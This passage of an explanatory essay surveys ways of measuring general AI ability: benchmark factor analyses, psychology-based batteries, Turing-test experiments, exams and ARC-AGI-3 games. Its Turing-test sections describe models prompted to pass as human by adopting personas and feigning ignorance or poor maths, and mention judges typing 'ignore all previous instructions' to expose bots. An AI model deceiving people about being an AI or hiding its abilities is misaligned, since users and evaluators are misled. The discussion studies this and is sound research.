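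Chollet proposes measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills instead. Suppose two programs reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, one after ten games and the other after ten million. They would score the same on a skill test, but the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition. His formal measure roughly takes the skill a system reaches on a range of tasks, gives more credit for tasks that differ from those it has already met, and divides by the knowledge built into it plus the experience it needed. He designed the ARC puzzles, predecessors of the ARC-AGI-3 games, to measure this.

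The definition captures Joscha Bach's objection that today's systems have to read so much. It is hard to apply to language models, because developers publish so little about their training data. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, treats efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence but questions whether the whole intuitive notion reduces to it. Chollet himself accepts that skill is the right thing to measure when the task is the end goal. A firm that wants its invoices processed has no reason to care how many invoices the model saw in training, unless the rules on invoices change every few months.

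### A common factor behind the scores

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He attributed this to a single general ability, which psychologists call *g*. They usually estimate it by finding one number per person, called a factor, that accounts for as much of the variation in test scores as possible. In people, this factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). If AI models have something similar, a model's scores on a few tests should predict its scores on the others.

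The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research organisation Epoch AI, relies on this assumption. It places models and benchmarks on one scale, using a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that depends on how much the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. The S-shaped function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) keeps the predicted score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, and a model two units above should score 88%. The curve flattens near the top, which represents saturation.

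None of these quantities is known in advance, so a computer starts with every C and D at zero and adjusts them, along with the slopes, until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Most models had scores on only some of the benchmarks, but the overlaps are enough to link them. If one model has scores on benchmarks 1 and 2, and another has scores on 2 and 3, their results on benchmark 2 show how the two models compare, which helps show how much harder benchmark 3 is than benchmark 1. The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI now sets it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) has 130 points and GPT-5 (2025) has 150.

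Ho and colleagues say plainly that no single number captures a model's capabilities. Their formula nevertheless explains 81% of the variation in scores, on average, on benchmarks with more than 40 results. Other studies have also found that scores go together:

- Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks put the models in exactly the same order. For benchmarks in different categories it was 0.68, only a little below the 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category.
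- A single factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026).
- *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes a method that fills in missing benchmark scores from the available ones. When two models differed by at least five points on a benchmark, the predicted scores put them in the right order 92.1% of the time.

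Part of the agreement between benchmarks comes from comparing old models with new ones. In a school with pupils aged five to fifteen, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Similarly, a 2026 model beats a 2023 model at almost everything, whether or not the skills are related. Epoch AI warns that this inflates correlations between benchmarks that span many years.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tried to remove the effect of model age. Zhu took twelve benchmarks from a public leaderboard and analysed the 96 model configurations with scores on all of them (one model at two reasoning settings counts as two configurations). The main factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared, and release date alone explained about half the differences between models on that factor. After Zhu adjusted every score for release date, the main factor's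 share fell to 59.6%. The size of the drop is very uncertain, and the data are compatible with no drop at all. There still seems to be a fairly strong common factor among models of the same age.

Four of Zhu's twelve benchmarks imitate paid work or tasks that take several steps with software tools. These four did not form a separate group under the statistical rule that Zhu had fixed beforehand. A plain average of the other eleven benchmarks explained a mean of 77% of the variation in each of the four, and using three factors instead raised that to 81%. (The eleven included the other work benchmarks, so this isn't purely a prediction from academic tests.) A model that does better in exams can therefore be expected to do better in simulated office work.

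Factor studies, though, compare models with one another and don't show how well any of them does in absolute terms. A single common factor could explain all the differences between models' scores even if the best model failed half the tasks. Astra's very different scores on FrontierMath and AutomationBench are also compatible with a single underlying ability, if one benchmark is much harder than the other. Similarly, a high position on Epoch's index shows that a model is ahead of its rivals, but no point on the scale marks where general ability begins.

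### Why the scores go together

A statistical factor need not correspond to anything inside the models. Krakauer distinguishes *g* as a summary of correlated scores from *g* as their cause, and psychologists still argue about whether a causal *g* exists in people. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* raises the same issue by describing two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on each of them because customers want models that are good at everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

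The difference matters for untested tasks. In the deep world, a model that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis should be able to learn how much milk a café needs. In the contingent world, it will learn this only when somebody trains it to, and the correlation between existing benchmarks doesn't predict how well it would do before that training.

Epoch AI found a little evidence for the contingent world. The main component captured about half the variation in its data, but there was also a second, much weaker one. Models that scored high on the second component were good at working through tasks on a computer but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Claude. Anthropic had put particular effort into coding agents, and that effort evidently didn't carry over to mathematics. Krakauer also found that the common factor weakened after models trained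 to reason at length appeared in late 2024, with its share of the variation falling from a peak of 92% to 64%. But the 64% figure is based on only four models, so it is at most a hint.

Training for a test can also hide a common factor. Unlike contamination, it involves only practice at the type of question, as a student gets from old exam papers, and it is legitimate and hard to avoid. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured its effect on 56 models. Among models trained with the same amount of computing power, those from after November 2023 beat older ones by 7 percentage points on MMLU, the 57-subject exam in the strong question, and by 19 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When the team gave every model the same extra practice on similar questions, the gap shrank to about half a point on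 both tests, so most of the newer models' advantage had come from better preparation.

If developers prepare their models for different benchmarks, those benchmarks will rank the models differently even if both depend on a single ability. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks. Before any extra training, two benchmarks ranked a pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time on average. After every model had been trained for each benchmark, they did so about 88% of the time. (Average Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between rankings, rose from 0.52 to 0.76.) Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

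This is better evidence for the deep world than raw correlations are, because it suggests that some models learn almost anything more readily than others. It also comes closer to what Chollet wanted to measure. But the models were small by current standards, and most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice. Equal practice is also hard to arrange. For reasoning tasks, *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) notes that the comparison can change substantially with the practice material researchers choose.

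### Batteries modelled on human psychology

Some researchers have tried to test every major kind of thinking, rather than rely on a few tasks to represent the rest. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It uses a leading theory of human cognitive abilities to divide intelligence into ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception, and adapts tests that psychologists use on people. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both did well in domains that depend on knowledge, but current models had serious weaknesses elsewhere, above all in storing long-term memories.

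GPT-5 was excellent at some things and nearly incapable of others, so describing it as 57% of the way to AGI may wrongly suggest that it was mediocre at everything. Closing the gap could take one breakthrough or many. Chollet's objection to chess as a test of general ability also applies to this battery. Psychologists chose these tests because they predict how people perform on tasks the tests leave out, but nobody has shown that they do the same for machines.

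Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI framework (2023) rates a system's performance separately from its generality. A later DeepMind paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), proposes a way to measure both. It lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, executive functions such as planning, and metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own thinking). It adds two more, problem solving and social cognition, that combine the others.

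Testers would give a system many tasks for each faculty, keep the tasks private and have an outside party check the results. They would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school. The system would then get a percentile for each of the ten faculties instead of one total score. A system below the human median on any faculty would probably struggle with some real-world tasks, while one above the median on all ten would do well in many settings.

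Few people would meet that second standard. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be at or above the median on all of them (0.5 to the power of 10). They are related, so the true share would be higher, but still well under half. Plenty of people who fall short, with a poor memory or little social sense, have demanding jobs.

The framework is so far mostly a plan. Burnell and colleagues say that there are no good tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and that many existing tests are public and therefore open to contamination. They also don't regard a cognitive profile as a substitute for testing a system on the actual work.

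### What a pass and a failure are worth

Bayes' rule gives a rough estimate of how much a test result should change someone's mind about whether a system is general. It multiplies the prior odds that the system is general by the chance that a general system would produce the result, divided by the chance that a narrow one would.

In this illustration with invented numbers, the probability that a system is general is 20% before any test, or odds of 1 to 4. A general system passes a certain kind of test 90% of the time, and a system trained narrowly for such tests passes 30% of the time. A pass therefore multiplies the odds that the system is general by 3 (0.9/0.3), and a failure divides them by 7 (0.7/0.1).

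| Result | Odds that the system is general | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No test yet | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| One pass | 3 to 4 | 43% |
| Four independent passes | About 20 to 1 | 95% |
| Four fully dependent passes | 3 to 4 | 43% |
| One failure | 1 to 28 | 3% |
| Three independent passes and one failure | 27 to 28 | 49% |

The gap between the two rows with four passes shows why the variety of the tasks matters. Passes are independent here if passing one test makes a narrow system no more likely to pass the next. They are fully dependent if a narrow system that passes one test always passes the rest, so the last three tests add no evidence. Fine-tuning a model on all four tasks in the weak question makes the passes almost fully dependent. Passes on four surprise tasks in unrelated fields would be much closer to independent.

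Sceptics often argue that failing an easy test is stronger evidence than passing one, and in this illustration they are right. When general systems pass more often than narrow ones, a failure outweighs a pass if the two pass rates add up to more than 100%. Here they add up to 120%. On an easier test that general systems pass 99% of the time and narrow ones 80%, a pass multiplies the odds that a system is general by only 1.2, but a failure divides them by 20. On a hard test, a pass is the stronger evidence. If general systems pass 30% of the time and narrow ones 2%, a pass multiplies the odds by 15, while a failure, which is common even among general systems, divides them by only 1.4.

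Passing a task can even be evidence against generality. In 1997, a machine that beat the world chess champion was more likely to be a dedicated chess program than a general intelligence that could also play chess.

How much a failure matters also depends on the definition of AGI. Under Wikipedia's 2016 wording, one genuine failure disqualifies a system, but if a definition requires only "most" tasks, a system can fail some easy ones and still qualify.

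A failure is weaker evidence when something other than the system's ability can cause it. Suppose that in one run out of five, a bad harness makes any system fail, however capable it is. The pass rates in the original illustration drop from 90% to 72% and from 30% to 24%. A pass still multiplies the odds by 3, but a failure now divides them by only 2.7, to about 1 to 11 instead of 1 to 28, so it is no longer stronger evidence than a pass. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show that harnesses can matter this much in practice. Errors in the test have the same effect, because a system that works out the right answer will fail if the answer key is wrong. Ho and colleagues note that some benchmarks contain many errors.

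Random variation is another reason not to rely on one attempt. Burnell and colleagues warn that the same system can get very different results when it repeats a task, particularly one with many steps. Testers should repeat a failed run, try a second harness and check that a person can pass under the same conditions before treating the failure as evidence about the model.

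## Imitation tests

The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the imitation game in 1950 to replace the question "Can machines think?" He considered that question "too meaningless to deserve discussion", as *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024) recounts. In the game's first form, a man and a woman sit out of sight and answer a judge's typed questions. The man pretends to be the woman, the woman tries to help the judge, and the judge decides which is which. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. The machine would succeed if it misled judges as often as the man did. Most later versions drop the comparison with the man and have a machine and a person compete to seem human.

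The judge can ask for a sonnet, a sum or a chess move, and can follow up if an answer seems weak. Nobody can train a system on a question the judge hasn't thought of yet, so an open conversation should sample the system's abilities more fairly than a fixed list of tasks, provided that judges ask varied and probing questions.

Many people believe that a machine passes the Turing test if it fools 30% of judges in five minutes. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, trace this to a prediction in Turing's paper. He expected that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes, but he did not make that the criterion. In 2014 the organisers of one contest used the 30% figure to announce that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed. Its developers had given it the character of a 13-year-old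 Ukrainian boy, which may have made judges more forgiving. According to *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014), it used the same tricks as ELIZA, a 1960s program that turned people's statements back on them and added stock phrases.

### Jones and Bergen's experiment

Language models have since done much better. The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen first reported their experiment in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) and published a fuller account in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In each game, a judge had five minutes to message a person and an AI system on a split screen, then chose which one was human. In a typical conversation, each side sent about four messages.

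GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B each played with two prompts. The basic prompt told the model to convince the judge in a Turing test that it was human, and included some recent news and details of the game. The persona prompt also told it to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. ELIZA and an older model, GPT-4o, served as baselines. The table shows how often judges picked each system as the human. A system indistinguishable from people would score 50%.

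| System | All games | Undergraduates | Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa, persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa, basic prompt | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 21% | 17% | 25% |

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score without making the model more knowledgeable or better at reasoning. With the basic prompt, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models can appear human but may be worse at working out how to do so. In this experiment, Jones and Bergen worked that out for them, picking the persona after trying five prompts on seven models.

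Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games. If they had been unable to tell it from a person, they would have picked it about half the time, so there was a difference and the judges misread it. Jones and Bergen explain that judges compare each player with their own idea of what a human or an AI is like, and that GPT-4.5 matched their idea of a human better than most of the real people did. The result is fragile because judges who practised and learned the right answer after each game might soon stop making this mistake. Nobody in the experiment got that feedback.

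### How the conditions change the result

Jones and Bergen later ran 396 games lasting 15 minutes each. OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5, which judges picked as the human in 59% of games. Judges picked LLaMa in 56%. All of these judges came from Prolific, so LLaMa's 56% should be compared with the 65% it scored among Prolific judges in the five-minute games. The extra time may have helped the judges a little, although a drop of that size could be due to chance.

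Temtsin and colleagues set no time limit and got a very different result. Judges took 14 minutes on average and identified GPT-4-Turbo as the machine in 36 of 37 games. The team also ran Turing's original game, in which a man imitates a woman, and judges were right in only 16 of 37 games. By Turing's own standard, the machine therefore had to mislead more than half of the judges, but it misled one. The team suspects that time limits explain why other studies found that models passed. But the model and the prompt probably mattered at least as much as the time limit. GPT-4-Turbo was an older model, and its prompt asked for formal language. GPT-4o, with no persona, lost almost four in five of Jones and Bergen's games, which lasted only five minutes.

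It also matters whether the judge can compare the machine with a person. *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria, 2025) tested one small model, Llama 3.2 1B, in two designs. In the first, each judge chatted with the model alone for two minutes, and only 18 of 41 realised it was a machine. In the second, judges had five minutes, talked to a person at the same time and earned a bonus for a correct answer, and 22 of 31 got it right. Several conditions changed at once, so it isn't clear which helped most. Still, a model with about one four-hundredth as many parameters as Jones and Bergen's LLaMa fooled most judges in the first test, which suggests that a pass under those conditions is almost no evidence of general ability.

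Jones and Bergen found that undergraduates judged more accurately than Prolific workers, perhaps because they could ask a fellow student about campus life or the latest slang. Knowing more about language models made no consistent difference. Judges were most often right when they typed something bizarre or told the other player to ignore all previous instructions. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful, probably because models are trained on so much text about both.

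Even judges who know the person being imitated may not reliably tell them from a machine. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a system from ten years of one researcher's messages and asked the researcher's friends and colleagues to tell the two apart. The judges were right in 13 of 20 games of up to ten minutes, which is compatible with guessing. However, the players had to discuss a set topic, so friends couldn't rely on questions about shared memories.

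Most of these experiments used only text. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) compared people with 37 AI systems on six tasks, including conversation, captioning images and estimating colours. A system could pass as human in one task and fail in another, so a test that allows images and audio gives it more ways to fail. The Loebner Prize reserved its gold medal for a version of the test that required a robot body, and never awarded it.

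### Three stricter specifications

Most forecasts have been about harder tests than these. Metaculus administrators interpreted the weak question's Loebner clause as requiring an adversarial test, in which reasonably well-informed judges actively try to expose the machine, because judges in past contests had asked programs Winograd-style questions about ambiguous words. Jones and Bergen's games would probably not count, because their judges were ordinary members of the public. Turing might have objected to the administrators' interpretation, since he said in 1952 that the judge should not be an expert on machines.

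The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor agreed on a longer test in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002). Kurzweil bet that a computer would pass by 2029. A three-person committee chooses the judges. It has one member from each side and a third who is meant to be neutral. The forecaster Matthew Barnett later wrote a specification for a "long, informed, adversarial" test, in which the judges and the competing humans must all be experts on AI and the ways it fails.

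| | Loebner silver (2018 format) | Kurzweil and Kapor | Barnett |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | Four, reasonably well informed | Three, chosen by the committee | Experts on AI, number not fixed |
| Competing humans | One per round | Three | Experts on AI, number not fixed |
| Length | 25 minutes per round, shared by one program and one person | Two hours per candidate for each judge, 24 hours in all | At least two hours in a row |
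| Media | Text | Text | Any, if natural language is allowed |
| Pass mark | Fool half the judges | Fool two of three judges, and match or beat two of the three humans on median rank for humanness | At least half the judges rate the AI as more human than at least 20% of the humans |

Barnett's test has the most demanding judges but the most lenient pass mark. The AI competes with five humans and passes if at least half the judges pick one of the humans as the likeliest impostor. With three judges, an AI that imitated people perfectly would have a one in six chance of being picked by each judge and would pass about 93% of the time, compared with the 69% given earlier for Loebner silver. The same AI would meet the wager's ranking requirement only a little more than half the time, and would still have to convince two judges that it was human. Kurzweil could therefore lose his bet through bad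 luck even if a system was good enough to pass Barnett's test reliably. The wager's rules require at least three trials per session but do not settle how many the computer has to win.

In October 2025, forecasters on Barnett's *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), a Metaculus question about the wager between Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor, put the chance of a pass at 85%. The median date for a pass on Barnett's own version of the test was May 2029, which implies a noticeably lower chance by the end of that year. This doesn't necessarily mean that forecasters thought the wager's test was easier, as the gap could also reflect whether each test will be held. Nobody has to hold Barnett's test, but the Long Now Foundation, which administers the wager, is due to hold a final test for it in 2029. According to Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell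 Kapor?*, no other test can settle the wager.

Nobody seems to have run an hours-long test with expert judges yet. Jones and Bergen leave both the longer length and the expert judges to future research.

### Whether a pass shows general ability

The argument that a pass shows generality depends on a hostile judge being able to expose a narrow system within two hours. Barnett argues, in a rationale quoted on Manifold, that a system would struggle to pass without wide knowledge, common sense, skill at deception and the ability to reason at least as well as people do. If it lacked any of these, a judge who understood AI would find the gap. A narrow system should therefore almost never pass, so even one pass would be strong evidence of generality.

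But that list includes skill at deception, which most people don't want from general AI. Steve Worswick, whose chatbot won the Loebner bronze medal in 2018, gave the example of asking for the population of Norway. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* quotes him as saying that "no idea" is a more human reply than the exact figure, but is neither intelligent nor useful. A model like GPT-6 Astra would have to hide most of its mathematical ability to pass. Judges do notice when a player knows too much. In Jones and Bergen's games, judges' verdicts were among the most likely to be right when they called a player human for not knowing something.

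A system can therefore fail because it is too capable, or because its developer trained it to admit that it is an AI. Neither failure is much evidence of whether it could do a job. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) summarises a related criticism, which philosophers and computer scientists have made since the 1980s, that the test rewards specifically human habits of culture and style that an intelligent machine has no particular reason to share.

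Pretending to be ignorant also limits what the judge can find out. In one prompt from an earlier study, Jones and Bergen told the model to be "pretty bad at math" and not very knowledgeable. If such a character refuses to do algebra, the judge can't tell whether the system can do it. In principle, the judge could test any ability through conversation, but the persona gives the system an excuse to avoid hard questions.

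Many judges don't ask hard questions. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, 61% of judges' conversations included small talk and only 12% included questions about knowledge or reasoning. When judges explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned a player's writing style (27%) or how the conversation flowed (23%). This is an old problem. Jason Hutchens, who programmed the winner of the 1996 Loebner contest, afterwards wrote an article called "How to pass the Turing test by cheating", according to the University of St Andrews' *The problem with the Loebner Prize*. He thought the game was an inadequate test of intelligence because fooling people can be so easy.

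Jones and Bergen reply that simple tricks can't fully explain a machine's success when it competes alongside a person, because it has to seem more human than half of the people it meets, not just plausible. But most of those people were also making small talk, and the model only had to be better at that. Jones and Bergen themselves suggest that the test measures humanlikeness more than intelligence.

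A long test with expert judges would answer these objections better. Over two hours, a judge could invent a card game, teach it to both players and see who plays it sensibly, or return to a remark from ninety minutes earlier. A system posing as a shy teenager could not use that persona to excuse failing at the game, because a shy teenager can learn a card game. The human players would be trying to help the judge, so a player who kept declining to answer would look suspicious by comparison. Even pretending not to know something takes some skill, because the system has to judge what a person of that age and background would know.

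So passing Barnett's test would be much better evidence of general ability than passing Jones and Bergen's, while failing either would be weak evidence against it. In knowledge work, Jones and Bergen's results suggest that models could take over brief exchanges, such as answering simple queries in a live chat, without anyone noticing. Passing Barnett's test would suggest that a system could also do most of what an ordinary person can do in a couple of hours of typing. It would not show that the system could keep a project going for a month, or that it had any specialist skill that the character it played was not supposed to have.

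### Keeping the examiner without the deception

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026) proposes the Turing-AGI Test. As in the Turing test, the judge can ask for anything, but the AI has to do work rather than pretend to be human. The candidate, either an AI system or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access and software such as a browser and Zoom. The judge designs several days of work that the candidate has not seen in advance. In Ng's example, the candidate trains as a call-centre operator and then takes calls, with feedback along the way. An AI system passes if it does the job as well as a skilled person.

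This removes the incentive to feign mistakes, which Ng thinks mattered a great deal in the Loebner contests, where simulated typing errors helped programs fool judges. It also tests whether a system can learn a job from the kind of training a new employee gets. Ng thinks developers tune their models to published benchmarks, but they can't do that for work the judge hasn't devised yet.

A pass would be better evidence that AI can replace knowledge workers than any imitation test could provide, at least for the job that the judge chose. But each job is only one task in the sample, so to support a claim that it could do 90% of remote jobs, a system would again need to pass on 29 randomly drawn jobs in a row. At three days each, the tests would take 87 days, and someone would have to pay the professionals it competes against. Ng doesn't specify how many jobs a system should do, who marks them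 or how skilled the human should be. Even a long run of passes wouldn't reveal problems that appear after the first few days, such as a customer coming back a month later with the same complaint.

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind and co-wrote the mathematical definition of intelligence described earlier, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that no single test could show that a system had reached human level. He would want a broad set of tests first, and then people deliberately looking for things that humans can do and the system can't. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of minimal AGI* describes a more detailed version. A system would count as "minimal AGI" if it passed tests of all the cognitive tasks that people typically perform, and if teams with full access to it then found no weak point after months of searching.

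Searching for a system's weak points makes the test harder to pass by luck. A system that can do 99% of tasks has about a 75% chance of passing 29 random ones, but testers who spend months looking for a task it can't do will probably find one. But the result depends on how hard they look and what they count as a weak point. A team could disqualify a system over an odd puzzle that most people can solve but that doesn't matter for any job.

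Legg's standard is also what most people can do, and most people can't prepare a company's accounts or draft a contract, so a system could meet it without being qualified for either job. But an employer could infer from a pass that the system probably has no surprising gap in the ordinary abilities that every office job requires, like remembering what a colleague said last week. That is hard to infer from the system's professional exam results.

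## Exams, puzzles and games

Software can mark an exam using an answer key, whereas a Turing test needs judges. It can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, then give the next model exactly the same test. Half of the eight tests in Metaculus' two questions are exams of this kind: Winogrande and SAT mathematics in the weak question, and MMLU and APPS in the strong one.

### From a question to a score

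MMLU has 14,042 test questions, each with four possible answers. Testing software gives the model each question, often after five solved examples from the same subject, and compares the letter the model picks with the answer key. The score is the percentage of correct answers. Random guessing scores about 25%, so a model could score 50% by answering only a third of the questions reliably and guessing the rest.

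The average score also depends on how the subjects are weighted. Professional law has 1,534 questions and abstract algebra has 100, so an average over all questions gives law about fifteen times the weight of algebra. An average of the 57 subject scores gives every subject equal weight.

Winogrande works the same way but offers two answers, so guessing scores 50%. The SAT converts the number of correct answers into a score between 200 and 800. In APPS, the model writes a program, and the software runs it on about 20 inputs and checks each output.

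Early models did badly on most of these exams, but scores rose quickly. The GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 figures in this table come from OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report.

| Exam | Early score | Later score | Metaculus pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44% (GPT-3, 2020) | About 92% (o1, 2024) | 90% |
| Winogrande | 79% (best model, 2019) | 87.5% (GPT-4, 2023) | 90% |
| SAT mathematics | 590 (GPT-3.5) | 700 (GPT-4) | About 600 |
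| APPS, interview level | Under 1% (best model, 2021) | No widely cited recent score | 90% |

Developers have since moved on to harder tests. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra gives about 40 results, none of them from these four exams. The results cover newer tests such as GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions on which Astra scored 96%. Astra would probably reach most of the old pass marks, but someone would have to run the old exams to confirm it.

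### What a high score can hide

Contamination is hard to rule out for an exam that has been on the web for years. OpenAI checked for it by searching GPT-4's training data for three random 50-character strings from each test question. This method finds exact copies but can miss a paraphrase or a translation.

Outsiders can't search the training data, so for *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models* (2023), Deng, Zhao and colleagues removed one of the wrong answers from an MMLU question and asked the model to fill the gap. Someone who knows the subject can pick the right answer but can't know how the examiner worded a wrong one. GPT-4 reproduced the exact missing text 57% of the time. Some wrong answers are easy to guess, but a rate that high is hard to explain unless the model had seen many of the questions.

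A model can also score higher by practising on similar questions, without seeing the test questions themselves. In 2022 a Google model called ST-MoE scored 96% on Winogrande after its developers fine-tuned it on Winogrande's training questions. GPT-4 scored 87.5% a year later without that fine-tuning. GPT-4 was clearly the more general system, but ranking the two by their Winogrande scores would put ST-MoE first.

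Gema and colleagues checked 5,700 MMLU questions by hand, 100 from each subject, for *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024). They estimated that 6.49% of the exam's questions contain an error, such as a wrong answer key, unclear wording or more than one correct answer. In virology, 57% of the questions they checked had errors.

The strong question used to require at least 75% in every subject. Suppose a system that knows virology perfectly takes the 100 questions that Gema and colleagues checked. It would get the 43 sound questions right, so to reach 75% it would have to match the answer key on 32 of the 57 flawed ones. By guessing, it would match about 14 of those and score 57%. Where the key is simply wrong, answering correctly would do worse than guessing. The system might still pass honestly by working out what the examiner meant, but a model that had memorised the key would pass easily.

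The rule would be hard to meet even with a perfect answer key. If each of the 57 subjects had 100 questions, a system with an 80% chance of answering each question correctly would, by chance, score below 75% in about five subjects. Correcting the key and lowering the threshold slightly would have kept the rule useful for identifying systems that are strong in some subjects and weak in others.

The 90% average is easier to defend. If about 6.5% of questions are flawed, a system that answers all the others correctly will score at least 93.5%. A score of 99% would be suspicious, because the system would have to agree with most of the examiners' mistakes.

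Errors in APPS tend to make scores too high. DeepMind's AlphaCode team, which built a programming system, examined a sample of programs that had passed all of their APPS tests and found that about 60% were wrong, because the tests covered too few inputs to expose the bugs. Passing every APPS test is therefore weaker evidence that a program is correct than it sounds, though this matters less for a strong model, which writes fewer wrong programs.

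### Puzzles that nobody has seen

François Chollet designed the ARC puzzles so that preparation would help little. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, and ARC Prize bases its official scores on puzzles it keeps private. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of them.

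Secrecy protected the individual puzzles but not the format. A developer can have a model invent puzzles of the same type, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked, then repeat this millions of times. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) concludes that something like this happened to the first two versions of the benchmark, perhaps by accident. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think saw only grids of numbers, but its reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches ARC's colour code even though the prompt had not mentioned it. The winning competition entry's score on the second version rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

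ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. Only 25 are public, and ARC Prize built the private ones to work differently, so that practice on the public games would help less. A game goes like this:

- The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. There are no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, and nobody explains the rules or the goal.
- The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell, though many games allow only some of these. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes are no use.
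- By trying things out, the player learns what moves, what blocks it and which arrangement ends the level.
- The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught.

ARC Prize paid nearly 500 members of the public to play in a San Francisco test centre. About ten people tried each game once, without practice. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. The human baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it.

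ARC Prize scores an AI system on each level by dividing the human baseline by the system's number of actions and squaring the result. Thinking between moves doesn't lower the score. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives an example in which people need 10 actions. A system that also takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels carry more weight, so a system that completes only the first four levels of a five-level game can't score more than 66.7% for it.

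ARC Prize states that people can solve 100% of the games, in the sense that at least two players solved each one. Most attempts failed, however. In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people finished 145 of 342 attempts at the public games, or 42%. Some may have run out of time or patience, since sessions lasted 90 minutes and each game had a soft limit of 20 minutes. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48%. A system that scores 100% therefore does much better than a typical person.

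### From under 1% to nearly 100%

Leading models started far below that. The table shows official scores on the private games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. In the last column, the harness keeps the model's reasoning from one move to the next.

| Date | Model | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
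| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

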